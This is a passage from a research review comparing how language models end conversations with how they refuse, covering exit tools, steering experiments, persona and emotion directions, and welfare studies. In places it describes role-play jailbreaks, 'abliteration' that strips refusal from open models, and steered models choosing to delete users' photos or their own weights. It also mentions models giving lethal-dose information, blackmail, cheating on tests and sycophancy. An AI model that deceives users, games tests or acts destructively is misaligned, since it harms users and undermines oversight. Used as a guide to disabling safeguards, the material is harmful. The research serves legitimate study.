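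Exits from harmless conversations are more convincing because those conversations contain little for the model to refuse. Ensign and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-7B's exits from WildChat into types, using the reasons the model wrote when it left. Some involved confusion about roles, for example when a user claimed to be the assistant, gave the model a new name or asked it to play a character. Others seemed to involve disgust. BailBench includes prompts of this type, such as a request to role-play finding a six-month-old tuna sandwich in a lunchbox.

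Qwen also left after users correctly pointed out its mistakes. In one case it wrote that ending the conversation would keep the user from relying on information that might be wrong. If that was the real reason, the exit was a form of harm-avoidance even though the user had asked for nothing harmful. But this classification of exits relies on the model's own explanations and comes from one small model and one method.

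Models also refuse without leaving. Ensign and colleagues looked for prompts that produce this result, and the most effective ones described an immediate danger to other people. In one, the user had set up a bomb in a crowded building and wanted help covering up the evidence. The model refused but chose to stay. The researchers attribute this to the chance that it could still talk the user out of hurting anyone. They did not test this explanation, for example by describing a similar crime that it was too late to prevent.

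Models may usually respond to harmful requests by refusing and staying in the conversation. Nine in ten BailBench prompts are harmful requests, and the typical model left the conversation in fewer than 4% of runs.

Exit and refusal can each occur without the other, so neither is simply a result of the other. Recognizing harm could still be one of several causes of both, since models also leave over disgust or confused roles and refuse when they lack an ability.

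### Exit and refusal rates across models

If exits were mostly another form of refusal, models that refuse more should also leave more. Ensign and colleagues compared the two rates across a wide range of models on BailBench and saw no clear relationship. Neither Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, nor distance correlation, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, gave a significant result. This does not rule out a relationship, especially since exit rates of only a few per cent leave little variation to correlate with refusal rates.

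Even a clear result would reveal little about internal representations. Two models could represent harm in the same way but refuse or leave at different levels of it. If training set the refusal and exit thresholds separately, refusal and exit rates could be unrelated across models even though each model used the same harm representation for both behaviours.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without an exit tool

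BailBench leaves out long, difficult conversations. Mehta (2026) studied these in Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*. Mehta ran 208 conversations from scripts of five to eight user messages, in which the user persisted whatever Claude replied. In 96 of them, Claude had an exit tool and a short paragraph of rules modelled on Anthropic's public description. In the other 112, it had neither.

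| Situation | Conversations Claude ended when it had the tool |
|---|---|
| User asks Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Repeated harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
| Endless pointless messages | 2 of 8 |
| Ordinary frustration | 2 of 12 |
| Verbal abuse | 0 of 16 |
| Claims of authority over Claude | 0 of 12 |
| Emotional dependency | 0 of 12 |
| User in distress | 0 of 8 |

In half of the 24 exits, Claude left because the user asked it to. Without the tool, it usually told such users that it could not end the conversation. A separate run of Sonnet 4.6 rated the transcripts without being told which condition they came from. On a five-point scale, it rated Claude's replies to these users 1.42 points less firm when Claude had the tool. Mehta suggests that Claude was expressing its firmness by leaving instead of in words. A simpler explanation is that Claude's replies were firmer without the tool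 because it had to turn down a request that it could otherwise grant.

When models left conversations involving harmful requests, they also refused the requests. In one conversation, a user who claimed to be a journalist kept asking for the exact words that recruiters use to draw teenagers into violent movements. Claude declined several times and left after the fifth message.

But in two other conversations, Claude gave harmful information and never left. In one, a user who claimed to be a medical student asked about lethal doses of common painkillers. Mehta argues that the exit tool is useful only if the model has already classified the request as unacceptable. This would fit the idea that refusal and exit both depend on recognising harm, but the transcripts cannot show whether Claude recognised it here.

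Claude never left because of insults, although the rules allowed it to leave over persistent abuse. It kept writing haikus for a user who called it a moron and a "useless piece of code". Mehta quotes a similar finding from the system card for Mythos Preview. That model was consistently negative about interacting with abusive users and wanted to be able to leave some conversations, but when asked directly, it usually preferred to try to help such users. Mehta's scripts contained no slurs and avoided the most severe abuse, so worse treatment might have led Claude to leave.

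The tool also did not make Claude firmer in the conversations where it faced the most pressure. When Claude had the tool, ratings of how much it tried to appease the user rose by 0.47 points under verbal abuse (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.92) and by 0.44 points under repeated harmful requests (0.06 to 0.88). Both intervals only just exclude zero, and Mehta made dozens of such comparisons, so one or two could exclude zero by chance. Any real change might also come from the rules that accompanied the tool. Mehta notes that their "last resort" wording may have discouraged Claude from escalating.

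### Different methods produce different exits

To compare exit with refusal inside a model, researchers must first decide which conversations count as exits, and this depends on how the model is offered the chance to leave. Ensign and colleagues found that the same model left on substantially different sets of prompts depending on whether they used the tool, the string or the inserted question. Changing the wording within a method affected how often the model left more than the kinds of situation it left.

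They suspected that the methods gave different results because some described the exit in the system prompt and others in a user message. But when they moved the inserted question into the system prompt, a new pattern of exits appeared that matched none of the original methods. They consider the disagreement unresolved.

Some disagreement would occur by chance. If a model left 2% of the time on every prompt, ten runs per prompt would produce at least one exit on about 18% of prompts. Repeating the runs with the same method would produce exits on about 18% again, but only about 3% of prompts would have exits both times. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because it should also have affected the comparisons between wordings.

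The order of the options in the inserted question also affects how often models leave, and this effect varies even within one model. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured one position on part of BailBench and the other on a different part. On 59 neutral prompts, the small model Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left 59% of the time when leaving was the first option and 11% of the time when continuing was first. An exit direction computed from such a model might largely reflect the order of the options.

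These differences make it doubtful that there is one exit representation to compare with refusal. A difference in means contains whatever distinguishes the conversations a model left from those it stayed in. Suppose the tool mostly produced exits over harmful requests, while the inserted question mostly produced exits over role confusion. The same model's tool exits would then probably give a direction closer to refusal than its answers to the question would. A direction computed from Sonnet 4.6's exits would have another problem, because in half of them the model was doing what the user asked.

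The methods also differ in timing. A model can use the tool or the string to leave instead of replying, but the inserted question comes only after it has replied. The Gemma-3-12B study used only an inserted question, so its results may not apply to exits through a tool.

Ensign and colleagues do not think this inconsistency makes the models' preferences unimportant, since human preferences also change with the wording of a question. They leave open whether exit, like refusal, depends on a single direction. Researchers could test this by computing a direction from exits through the tool, ablating it, and checking whether the model also leaves less often through the string and the inserted question. If only tool exits became rarer, the results of comparing that direction with the refusal direction might not apply to other ways of leaving.

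## What drives the decision to leave inside the model

Ensign and colleagues asked whether a single direction controls exit, and whether a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) could detect with little compute that a model is inclined to leave. The Gemma-3-12B study comes closest to answering whether a single direction controls exit. Its author concluded that exit and refusal have distinct mechanisms, and that explaining makes Gemma leave, with no sign of discomfort. The experiments link explaining with leaving, but the evidence that exit and refusal are separate is weaker, because much of the apparent separation may come from how the researcher chose and applied the directions.

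### Two directions that overlapped

The researcher ran each of the 1,630 BailBench prompts 20 times, ten with each order of the options in the pause message, for 32,600 runs in total. To guard against position bias, the researcher kept only cases where the order did not change the outcome, which left about 16,000. It is unclear from the write-up whether these are single runs, in which case order effects and unclear answers removed half the data, or matched pairs, in which case almost nothing was lost.

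An answer counted as an exit if it contained the symbol for switching to a new conversation. The researcher identified refusals by Arditi and colleagues' stock phrases, so the conversations in which Gemma had "complied" may include deflections that used none of those phrases. The exit direction came only from these conversations. If Gemma deflected more often in the ones it then left, the direction would contain some soft refusal.

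The researcher computed both directions at layer 31. Steering along either one changed both exit and refusal, so neither was specific to one behaviour.

### A feature for leaving

To separate the two, the researcher turned to Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3 models. One feature at layer 31 strongly changed how often Gemma left and barely changed how often it refused. The researcher used this feature in place of the original exit direction, and then subtracted it from the refusal direction:

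r' = r − (r·f)f

Here r is the original refusal direction, f is the feature's direction scaled to length one, and r' is the cleaned refusal direction. In the final comparison, steering with the feature changed exits but not refusals, and steering along r' changed refusals but not exits. The researcher presents this as a clean double dissociation.

The subtraction guarantees that r' and f are at right angles, so their lack of overlap is not a finding. Refusal may still share other features with exit. Suppose the original refusal direction has 2 units of a refusal-specific component, 1 unit of the exit feature and 2 units of harm, while the exit direction has 2 units of the exit feature and 2 units of harm. If these components are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two directions is 0.71. Subtracting the exit feature from the refusal direction lowers the cosine only to 0.5,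 because both directions still contain harm.

Given an overlap like this, r' could still have changed exits. It did not, which is some evidence for separate mechanisms, but the strength of that evidence depends on when the researcher steered.

### Steering at different times

The researcher steered along the cleaned refusal direction while Gemma wrote its first reply, but steered with the exit feature only after that reply was complete, while Gemma answered the pause message. The refusal label depends only on the first reply, so steering with the exit feature could not have changed the refusal rate, whatever the feature represents.

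| What the researcher steered | While Gemma wrote its first reply | While Gemma answered the pause message |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned refusal direction | Refusals changed, exits did not | Not described |
| Exit feature | Not described | Exits changed, refusals could not |

The study may contain better evidence than the table suggests. The original exit direction changed refusals, so the researcher must have steered along it during the first reply. If the feature went through the same test when the researcher selected it, its weak effect on refusal is informative. But the write-up gives the timing of steering only for the feature and the cleaned direction in the final comparison.

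The result for the refusal direction avoids this problem, because the exits came after the steering and could have been affected by it. The steering changed how often Gemma refused, but Gemma left about as often as before. Its decision to leave therefore seems to depend little on whether it has just refused. Ensign and colleagues found that several models left more often after reading a stock refusal by GPT-4. Gemma may differ from those models, or a model may react differently to another model's refusals than to its own.

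However, the steering had stopped by the time Gemma decided whether to leave, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the refusal direction were active during that decision. Filling the two empty cells of the table would provide the missing evidence: how often Gemma leaves when the refusal direction is added during the pause message, and how often it refuses when the exit feature is added during the first reply.

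The refusal direction might record a past refusal, because it came from a point after the first reply. Adding it during the first reply changed how often Gemma refused, so it cannot be only a record. But a direction that represents apologetic text could also change the refusal rate, by making the model write an apology.

### What the feature may be doing

The researcher chose the feature because it affected exit much more than refusal. A search through thousands of features may well find one like this even if exit and refusal normally share most of their causes. The result shows that someone can change Gemma's exits without changing its refusals, but not that Gemma normally uses this feature when it leaves. Ablating the feature and counting the remaining exits would test this. The study also doesn't describe comparing the feature with random directions of the same size.

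Gemma answered with one of two symbols, a green circle for continuing and a pair of arrows for switching. The feature might also just make the arrows more likely, rather than the choice to switch, much as the refusal direction in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may have made models answer "No" whatever the question. Changing the order of the options does not rule this out, because each symbol kept its meaning. Ruling it out would require swapping the meanings.

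The study covers one model and one way of offering an exit, and appears to have no published replication. Its author suggests repeating the main tests with an exit tool, an exit string and other models.

### Explaining and leaving

The researcher then examined the texts that most strongly activated the exit feature in WildChat and the Pile, a large general text collection. Most were structured explanations, such as definitions, policy documents and FAQ answers, rather than texts about discomfort or wanting to stop.

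This suggested that explaining might make Gemma leave, so the researcher tested three versions of the pause message without steering. The original invited the model to write about its choice, the second told it to answer with only the symbol, and the third required it to explain its reasoning before giving the symbol. Forbidding an explanation roughly halved the exit rate, while requiring an explanation more than doubled it.

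The author suggests that explaining its choice makes the model more reflective. Continuing after a harmful request is hard to justify given the model's safety training, so a model that has to justify its choice is more likely to leave. This is plausible, but the required explanation also made Gemma write more before it chose, and most of that text was presumably about a harmful conversation. A useful control would require Gemma to explain something unrelated, such as how rain forms, before giving the symbol. If exits rose just as much, the content of the explanation would not matter.

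The prompt experiment also doesn't show that the feature is responsible for the effect. The researcher could check this by ablating the feature while requiring an explanation. If exits stayed high, explaining would be increasing them in some other way. Steering with a feature for explanatory text may also make Gemma write an explanation, which then makes it more likely to leave. In that case, steering should do little when Gemma is allowed to answer only with the symbol.

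Ensign and colleagues had tested a milder version of the same change by removing the invitation to keep a journal from their inserted question and adding one to the tool and the string. Their rewordings often changed exit rates, so an effect of explanation would not be unusual.

They also found that written reasoning does not reliably make the choice more accurate. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B to confirm the 1,852 exits that came from misreading the inserted question, it caught 3 of the mistakes when it answered directly and 166 when it reasoned first. More reasoning can change how often a model leaves without making its answer a more reliable indication of why it leaves.

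The form of the question may also matter. Qwen sometimes wrote that it had chosen to leave because the inserted question was too formal, and in one case mentioned a "formal script-like structure". The pause message given to Gemma has the same form, listing conditions and the response for each. If the feature responds to policy-like text, the question may activate it regardless of what the user has said. Comparing the feature's activity on the same question worded casually and formally would test this.

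### Attention and written reasoning

If explaining makes the model reconsider the conversation, the exit feature might work by directing the model's attention back to the harmful request. The researcher tested this on 50 samples, with the feature strongly added, strongly subtracted or left alone, and compared attention from the position where Gemma chose its symbol at layers 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The first turn's share of that attention, adjusted for the turn's length, stayed at about 23–24% in all three conditions, although the exit rate changed greatly. The researcher inferred that the feature changes how later layers process the content rather than where the model attends.

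This null result is weaker than it looks. Steering at layer 31 cannot affect earlier layers at the same position, so the shares at layers 15 to 30 could change only if Gemma first wrote different text. Only layers 35 and 40 provided a direct test. An average over many attention heads can also hide a change in a few of them. If the result holds, the exit feature works differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal feature, which lowered attention to the right answer.

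Within the first turn, about 99% of the attention went to the user's request and 1% to Gemma's reply. This fits the finding that changing the reply from compliance to refusal made little difference to exits. But language models often place much of their attention on the first tokens, regardless of their content. If the count included those tokens, the 99% may overstate how much the request mattered.

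The researcher also repeated the setup with Kimi K2-Thinking, an open reasoning model, to read its reasoning before it chose whether to leave. Most of the reasons it gave for leaving were about safety, namely that the request had violated its principles and that continuing would be harmful. Across thousands of runs, Kimi rarely helped with a request and then left. In the few cases where it did, it treated the conversation as a test or a role-play. For example, it wrote a revolutionary manifesto and then left on the grounds that leaving would suit the theme.

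These traces may not reflect what caused Kimi's choice, and Kimi sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated. Even so, they fit poorly with the idea that exit and refusal are completely separate. If Kimi leaves because it judges a request harmful, that judgement can also make it refuse, even if separate later steps produce the two behaviours.

### Whether leaving is a sign of discomfort

Much of the interest in exit comes from AI welfare, and Anthropic describes Claude's ability to leave as an ongoing experiment. On a welfare interpretation, a model leaves because the conversation puts it in a state that has the causes and effects of discomfort, whether or not the model feels anything. Researchers call such a state functional.

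The main behavioural evidence is in *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed models pairs of conversations as if the models had taken part in them, asked which had made them happier or less sad, and used the choices to calculate a score for each conversation. In a separate test, models could call a function to end a conversation, and they did so more often in conversations with low scores.

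In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical assessment of three such studies, Williams (2026) proposes a rival explanation. A model may have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that judgement may lead it both to end the conversation and to report being sad about it. The correlation was also much stronger in some models than in others.

The scores give this explanation some support. On the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* page, which presents the same study, jailbreak attempts score lowest (−1.63), and violent threats (−1.33) and help with deception or fraud (−1.13) are also well below zero, while coding scores +0.70. But talking to a user in crisis scores −1.34, and writing low-quality text for search engines scores −1.17. Neither is a harmful request in the usual sense, so a judgement about harm probably doesn't explain all the scores.

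A low score does not necessarily lead to an exit either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never left a conversation with the distressed users in Mehta's study, although its rules may have prevented it from leaving.

Ren and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 12 open models. The probes predicted the models' choices between conversations with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the scores themselves. Because the probes predict reported preferences, they are only indirect evidence on whether a probe can detect exit. Ren and colleagues did not steer along the probes' directions to see whether models would leave. Williams suggests this experiment, with the conversation held fixed, and also notes that a model that ends a conversation may be trying to stop what is happening in it or to change its own internal state.

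The Gemma-3-12B study argues against a welfare interpretation in that setting, because the exit feature responded to explanation and Kimi's reasoning was about policy. The way the feature was selected weakens the first reason. If harmful requests caused something like discomfort, it would probably make a model refuse as well as leave. A feature for that state would then affect both behaviours, so a search for a feature that affects only exit would reject it. The study gives a good reason to doubt that every exit expresses discomfort, but it could easily have missed discomfort as one cause among several.

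Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, propose tests for claims that a model has a particular internal state. One test is whether several measures of the state agree, and another is whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Exit does poorly on the first test, because a model leaves different conversations depending on whether it exits by calling a tool, writing a string or answering an inserted question.

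If discomfort drives exits, steering a model towards something like discomfort should make it seek a way out. The closest experiment is in *The Pain Axis*, where Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models by comparing sentences about painful situations with matched controls. They then offered Qwen 2.5 models a choice between buttons, some of which deleted the user's photographs or the model's own weights. Steered and fine-tuned models chose the harmful buttons in 51–94% of trials, even when the button offered nothing in return, compared with 0–5% without steering. They conclude that the direction disrupts harm-avoidance more than it produces attempts to escape.

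*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt the escape interpretation. In the original trial logs, models pressed a button that offered harmless relief in 55.7% of trials with the pain direction and 86.4% of trials with a sham treatment. If the pain direction had produced a state that motivated escape, models should have pressed the button more often than under the sham.

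The re-test also found a strong order effect. In a version without the extra fine-tuning, the steered model deleted the photographs in 92.1% of trials when the relief button was described first and 15.8% when it was described second. The direction still had effects specific to pain when the alternative was a harmless action. But none of the buttons ended a conversation, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about exit.

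### What the original overlap may mean

Gemma's original directions had mixed effects, which is evidence of partial sharing. This evidence deserves some weight because those directions were averages of activity in real runs. The cleaned refusal direction was constructed, and Gemma's activations may rarely move along it alone. The behaviours may therefore usually change together, even if a researcher can separate them.

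Differences in the severity of the requests might still explain the mixing, but the existing data could help rule this out. The researcher ran each prompt 20 times, so some prompts probably led Gemma to leave in some runs and stay in others. Subtracting the activations in the stay runs from those in the leave runs of the same prompt would hold the request constant. The same method would work for refusal. If the resulting directions still changed both behaviours, differences in severity could not explain the mixing.

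A model's general evaluation of a task is one possible shared cause of refusal, exit and harm-avoidance. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose, using a pool that included BailBench prompts. Adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other could move the chance that Gemma chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%. Random directions had no effect. Refusals stayed near their usual rate in that test, but on harmful prompts the same direction could override them.

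A direction that tracks how much a model favours a task could plausibly also affect whether it leaves, but Gilg and colleagues' main experiments did not give Gemma a way to leave. The direction is also unlikely to be the whole mechanism. As Williams notes, ablating it barely changed Gemma's ordinary choices, and steering had no effect on choices in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

Jhaveri and colleagues describe another candidate, a direction that tracks how well a model is doing relative to its goals. Steering along it changed a model's confidence, its tendency to backtrack and its refusals of harmless requests together. Exits from conversations without harmful content would best test both candidates. For example, models sometimes leave after a user corrects them, and a sense of doing badly could explain those exits, while recognition of harm could not.

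## Persona, emotion and decisions unrelated to harm

Refusal, exit and withholding might change together because something earlier in the model influences all three. Candidates include the model's general evaluation of a task, its persona (the character it takes on in a conversation) and its representations of emotions such as anger or calm. Persona and emotion representations can both change how often a model refuses. The experiments on these two measured refusals, harmful answers and choices between tasks, but not exits, so they test only part of the common-cause idea.

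### Steering towards a compliant persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They instructed each model either to answer every question fully or to be evasive, then subtracted the average activations under the evasive instructions from those under the instructions to answer fully. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful requests. In further runs, they also ablated the same direction or a random one at a single layer.

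| Intervention | Llama's refusals | Qwen's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal in earlier layers, and that the persona determines in the late layers whether the refusal appears in the reply.

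The layer 20 result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers added and removed the direction at the same place. With p as the persona direction scaled to length one,

(x + αp) − ((x + αp)·p)p = x − (x·p)p

The added αp cancels out, whatever its size, so this condition is the same as ablating the persona direction in an unsteered model. It shows that refusal hardly depends on the models' own activity along that direction at layer 20, but it does not explain how the added persona works.

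Layer 22 is a better test because two more layers had processed the added persona by then. Ablation there still restored most of Llama's refusals, but at layer 24 it came too late for about half of the requests. The persona therefore had much of its effect after layer 22, though it could not have acted much earlier because Zhong and Li added it at layer 20. A persona that comes from the prompt might also affect how the model recognises harm.

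Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona. Llama's refusal rate stayed at 2.6%, which they interpret as a sign that the persona blocks refusal later in the network. But the early addition seems to have disrupted refusal by itself, which could also explain the result. With the persona ablated at layer 22, Llama refused 85.9% of requests without the added direction and only 31.9% with it. Zhong and Li acknowledge this possibility and base their main claim on the ablations.

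The word "persona" may be misleading here, because the direction may represent willingness to answer more than any particular character. The evasive instructions told the models to refuse, withhold details and redirect the user, so the direction runs from declining when instructed to answering when instructed. Wang and colleagues found that ablating safety directions leaves instructed refusals largely intact, which would be consistent with a small overlap between this direction and the usual refusal direction.

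The steered models did not always help, either. In steered Llama, 42.2% of replies were harmful and 56.2% were neither harmful nor open refusals. Zhong and Li label the second group degenerate and describe it as typically incoherent or off-topic, but some of these replies may be deflections or harmless answers. In unsteered Qwen, 25.9% of replies fell into the same category, and both steered models answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently. The share of Llama's replies that were not harmful fell from 99.0% to 57.8%, a much smaller drop than in open refusals. It is unclear how many of the remaining non-harmful replies were avoidance and how many were broken text.

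### How a small overlap can have a large effect

At layer 20, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that the persona cannot work by simply cancelling refusal, because the two directions would then have a cosine close to −1. But a long push along the persona direction can lower the refusal reading a lot even when the cosine is far from −1, because the change in the reading is the length of the push times the cosine. Suppose a request has a reading of 5 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses anything above 2. With a cosine of −0.18, a push of 20 units changes the reading by 20 × −0.18, or −3.6, so it falls to 1.4 and the model answers.

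Researchers could test whether the persona direction stops refusals through direct cancellation by removing its refusal component before adding it. The direction would keep 98% of its length in Llama and 96% in Qwen. If it still stopped refusals, direct cancellation could not be the explanation.

Directions at right angles can still interact in later layers. The gate that Zhong and Li propose would be one such interaction. It might be a late unit that starts an apology only when the refusal reading is high and the compliant reading is low, but they did not look for the components that implement it. The two directions might also have opposing effects on the opening words of the reply, with one making "I can't" more likely and the other "Here is".

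The cosine was a poor predictor of the effect's size. Qwen had the larger overlap, but its refusals fell by 37 percentage points, while Llama's fell by 96.

The sign can also change depending on the model and on what counts as a persona. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measures the direction that a role-play framing adds to a harmful prompt. This direction pointed partly towards refusal in the transformers the paper covers, but partly away from it in every non-transformer model. In one setting where the cosine with refusal was −0.30, role-play attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when the researchers only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona, and 17.5% when they did both. Persona and refusal therefore seem to contribute separately in that setting, and correcting one does not fully make up for the other.

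### The Assistant Axis

Anthropic published research on a broader persona direction called the "Assistant Axis". The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. The axis is each model's average activation as the default Assistant minus its average activation as other characters, and it roughly matches the direction along which the characters differ most. Some of the models' base versions had a very similar axis before any training as assistants.

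The researchers then tested 1,100 jailbreak attempts that asked the models to play a character willing to help with harm. Steering towards the Assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful replies. Some replies became refusals, while others engaged with the topic safely and constructively. When steered, Llama redirected a question that it had answered harmfully while playing a violent eco-extremist. Steering along one direction can therefore produce both refusal and redirection, as we would expect if they had a common cause. A milder intervention, which only kept activations from drifting outside their normal range along the axis, cut harmful replies by about half without reducing the models' other abilities.

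Zhong and Li computed their own version of the axis in their two smaller models. Its cosine with the compliant persona was 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. From these cosines alone, one would expect steering towards the Assistant to slightly reduce refusals. Anthropic found instead that it reduced harmful replies, though in larger models and on attacks that depend on role-play. Steering may work by making the model less likely to adopt the harmful character. The model would then respond to harmful requests as it usually does, even if the axis and the refusal direction were unrelated.

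Models also drifted away from the Assistant end of the axis without any attack, mainly in simulated conversations where users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. In a separate test, the researchers gave models a character to play and then made a harmful request. Models close to the Assistant end rarely complied, while some of those far from it complied at substantial rates. Ensign and colleagues recorded exits that seemed to come from confusion about roles, so a useful next experiment would be to steer models along the axis and count exits as well as refusals.

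A persona can also change which tasks a model favours. Gilg and colleagues rewrote 500 harmful BailBench requests as harmless requests on the same topics. They gave Gemma-3-27B a reply that fulfilled each request and read the activations with their preference probe. Readings for the harmful versions were 4.52 points lower than for the harmless ones when the model was the default Assistant, but 1.15 points higher when the prompt gave it an evil persona. This reversal did not appear in a comparison probe that used a separate text-embedding model, so the wording of the conversation probably does not explain it.

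This supports the idea that a persona can affect behaviour by changing how the model evaluates a task, which then affects whether it refuses or leaves. But this may not hold generally. When Gilg and colleagues compared the default Qwen-3.5-122B with a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, a probe for either model was essentially useless on the other.

### Emotion and the words of refusal

Emotion is harder to separate from language, because emotional steering also changes which words a model is likely to write. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a large collection of labelled texts to compute a valence axis (unpleasant to pleasant) and an arousal axis (calm to agitated) in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models.

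Llama refused 86.5% of harmful HarmBench requests without steering. This rose to 93.5% with moderate steering toward lower arousal and fell to 59.5% with moderate steering toward higher arousal. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. At the highest strength, refusals fell to 5%, but between 29% and 71% of outputs from arousal steering were abnormal. The Qwen models needed steering about seven times as strong for comparable effects.

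The same axis affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On political questions, Llama matched the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 61% when steered toward lower arousal and 84% when steered toward higher arousal. A shared representation of going along with the user could explain this. Sun and colleagues propose a shallower explanation, lexical mediation, in which typical words of refusal and compliance lie in different regions of the emotional space, so steering changes how likely the model is to write them.

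To test this, they identified 21 tokens typical of either refusals or compliant replies, and fixed each token's score throughout the reply at the value Llama gave it at the start. Without any emotional steering, this lowered the refusal rate from 86.5% to 26.0%, while fixing the scores of 21 random tokens had no effect. Open refusal in Llama evidently depends on these tokens. The drop does not mean that Llama became more likely to help, since a model that cannot write "I can't" may deflect or produce broken text.

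Testing exits could help show whether arousal affects refusal mainly through vocabulary or by changing how the model evaluates the conversation. A model exits by calling a tool or writing a special string, which uses none of the usual words of refusal. Steering on arousal should therefore change refusals much more than exits if it works mainly through vocabulary, and should change both if it alters the evaluation.

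### Distress in harmless requests

Emotion in the user's message can also affect refusal. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) placed a first-person statement of distress before otherwise unchanged requests. They counted a harmless request as refused if the model gave no substantive answer, so their refusal counts include deflections. In one example, the model comforted the user and ignored the question.

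With the added distress, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 18.23% to 21.35% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.73% to 22.92% in Qwen3-8B. Activations on these requests moved towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen. Activations on harmful requests hardly moved, and the models still answered almost none of those requests.

Miao and colleagues then tested whether this movement caused the extra refusals. They selected the sparse autoencoder features that aligned best with their refusal direction and measured how distress changed those features on average. Reversing that average change lowered Qwen's refusals from 22.92% to 18.75% and Llama's from 21.35% to 20.83%. This undid about a quarter of the increase in Qwen and a sixth of the much smaller increase in Llama. Distress seems to act partly through refusal features, but most of its effect must come from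 features outside the selected set, or from changes that vary between requests, which the average does not capture.

The direction of the effect is surprising because distress involves both unpleasantness and agitation, and Sun and colleagues found that steering towards agitation made models refuse less. The unpleasantness may have mattered more than the agitation. Steering Llama towards negative valence, or unpleasantness, raised its refusals on XSTest from 8% to 55%, although the effect of valence was less consistent on other test sets. A user's distress and an emotional direction inside the model may also be different things, since a model can recognise that a user is upset without responding in an upset way.

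### Emotion and preference in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found a closer connection between emotion and preference. They computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories in which a character feels the emotion but the word for it never appears.

Researchers asked a language model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and to reject those that activated "hostile" (−0.74). Adding "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score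 by 212 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, those whose activation correlated more positively with preference also tended to raise scores more when added (a correlation of 0.85).

There is less evidence on refusal. When a user asked for ways to increase gambling among young people with low incomes, the "angry" direction was active while Claude reasoned about the harm, and somewhat less active once it refused. It was also active in refusals of harmful requests during training. But text about exploiting vulnerable people would probably activate a representation of anger whether or not anger helps to cause the refusal. The main steering experiments do not settle whether it does, because they measured preferences, blackmail, cheating on programming tests and sycophancy.

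Training as an assistant also consistently weakened the model's preference for unsafe and misaligned activities, but its choices otherwise remained highly correlated with the base model's. This may be the same aversion that appears as refusal in an actual conversation.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. They found no direction that stays active for as long as a character is in a given state, though the model can access earlier emotions through attention. If emotion contributes to exit, then, it probably does not do so as a mood that builds up over a conversation. A test of exit should therefore read the emotion directions when the model decides whether to leave, and then steer along them at that point.

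### Forecasts from models that no longer refuse

Another way to look for shared representations is to remove refusal and see what else changes. People often alter open models' weights so that the refusal direction no longer has any effect, then distribute the models as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two such models with their originals on a task that involves no harm.

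The models were versions of Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (30 billion). Each played a research director at an investment fund and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall, using a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate transcript. The task covered 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each forecast and 21,600 in total. The original models never refused. Weekly stock movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model should reflect their inclinations rather than their skill.

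| Change after refusal ablation | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Share of forecasts with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |
| Length of the model's required self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

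Fafuła preregistered the prediction about optimism. It held in both rising and falling markets, so the refusal-ablated models were not just following the trend more closely. Another preregistered prediction, that ablation would make very low confidence rarer, failed because such confidence almost never occurred in any of the four models. The other results are exploratory.

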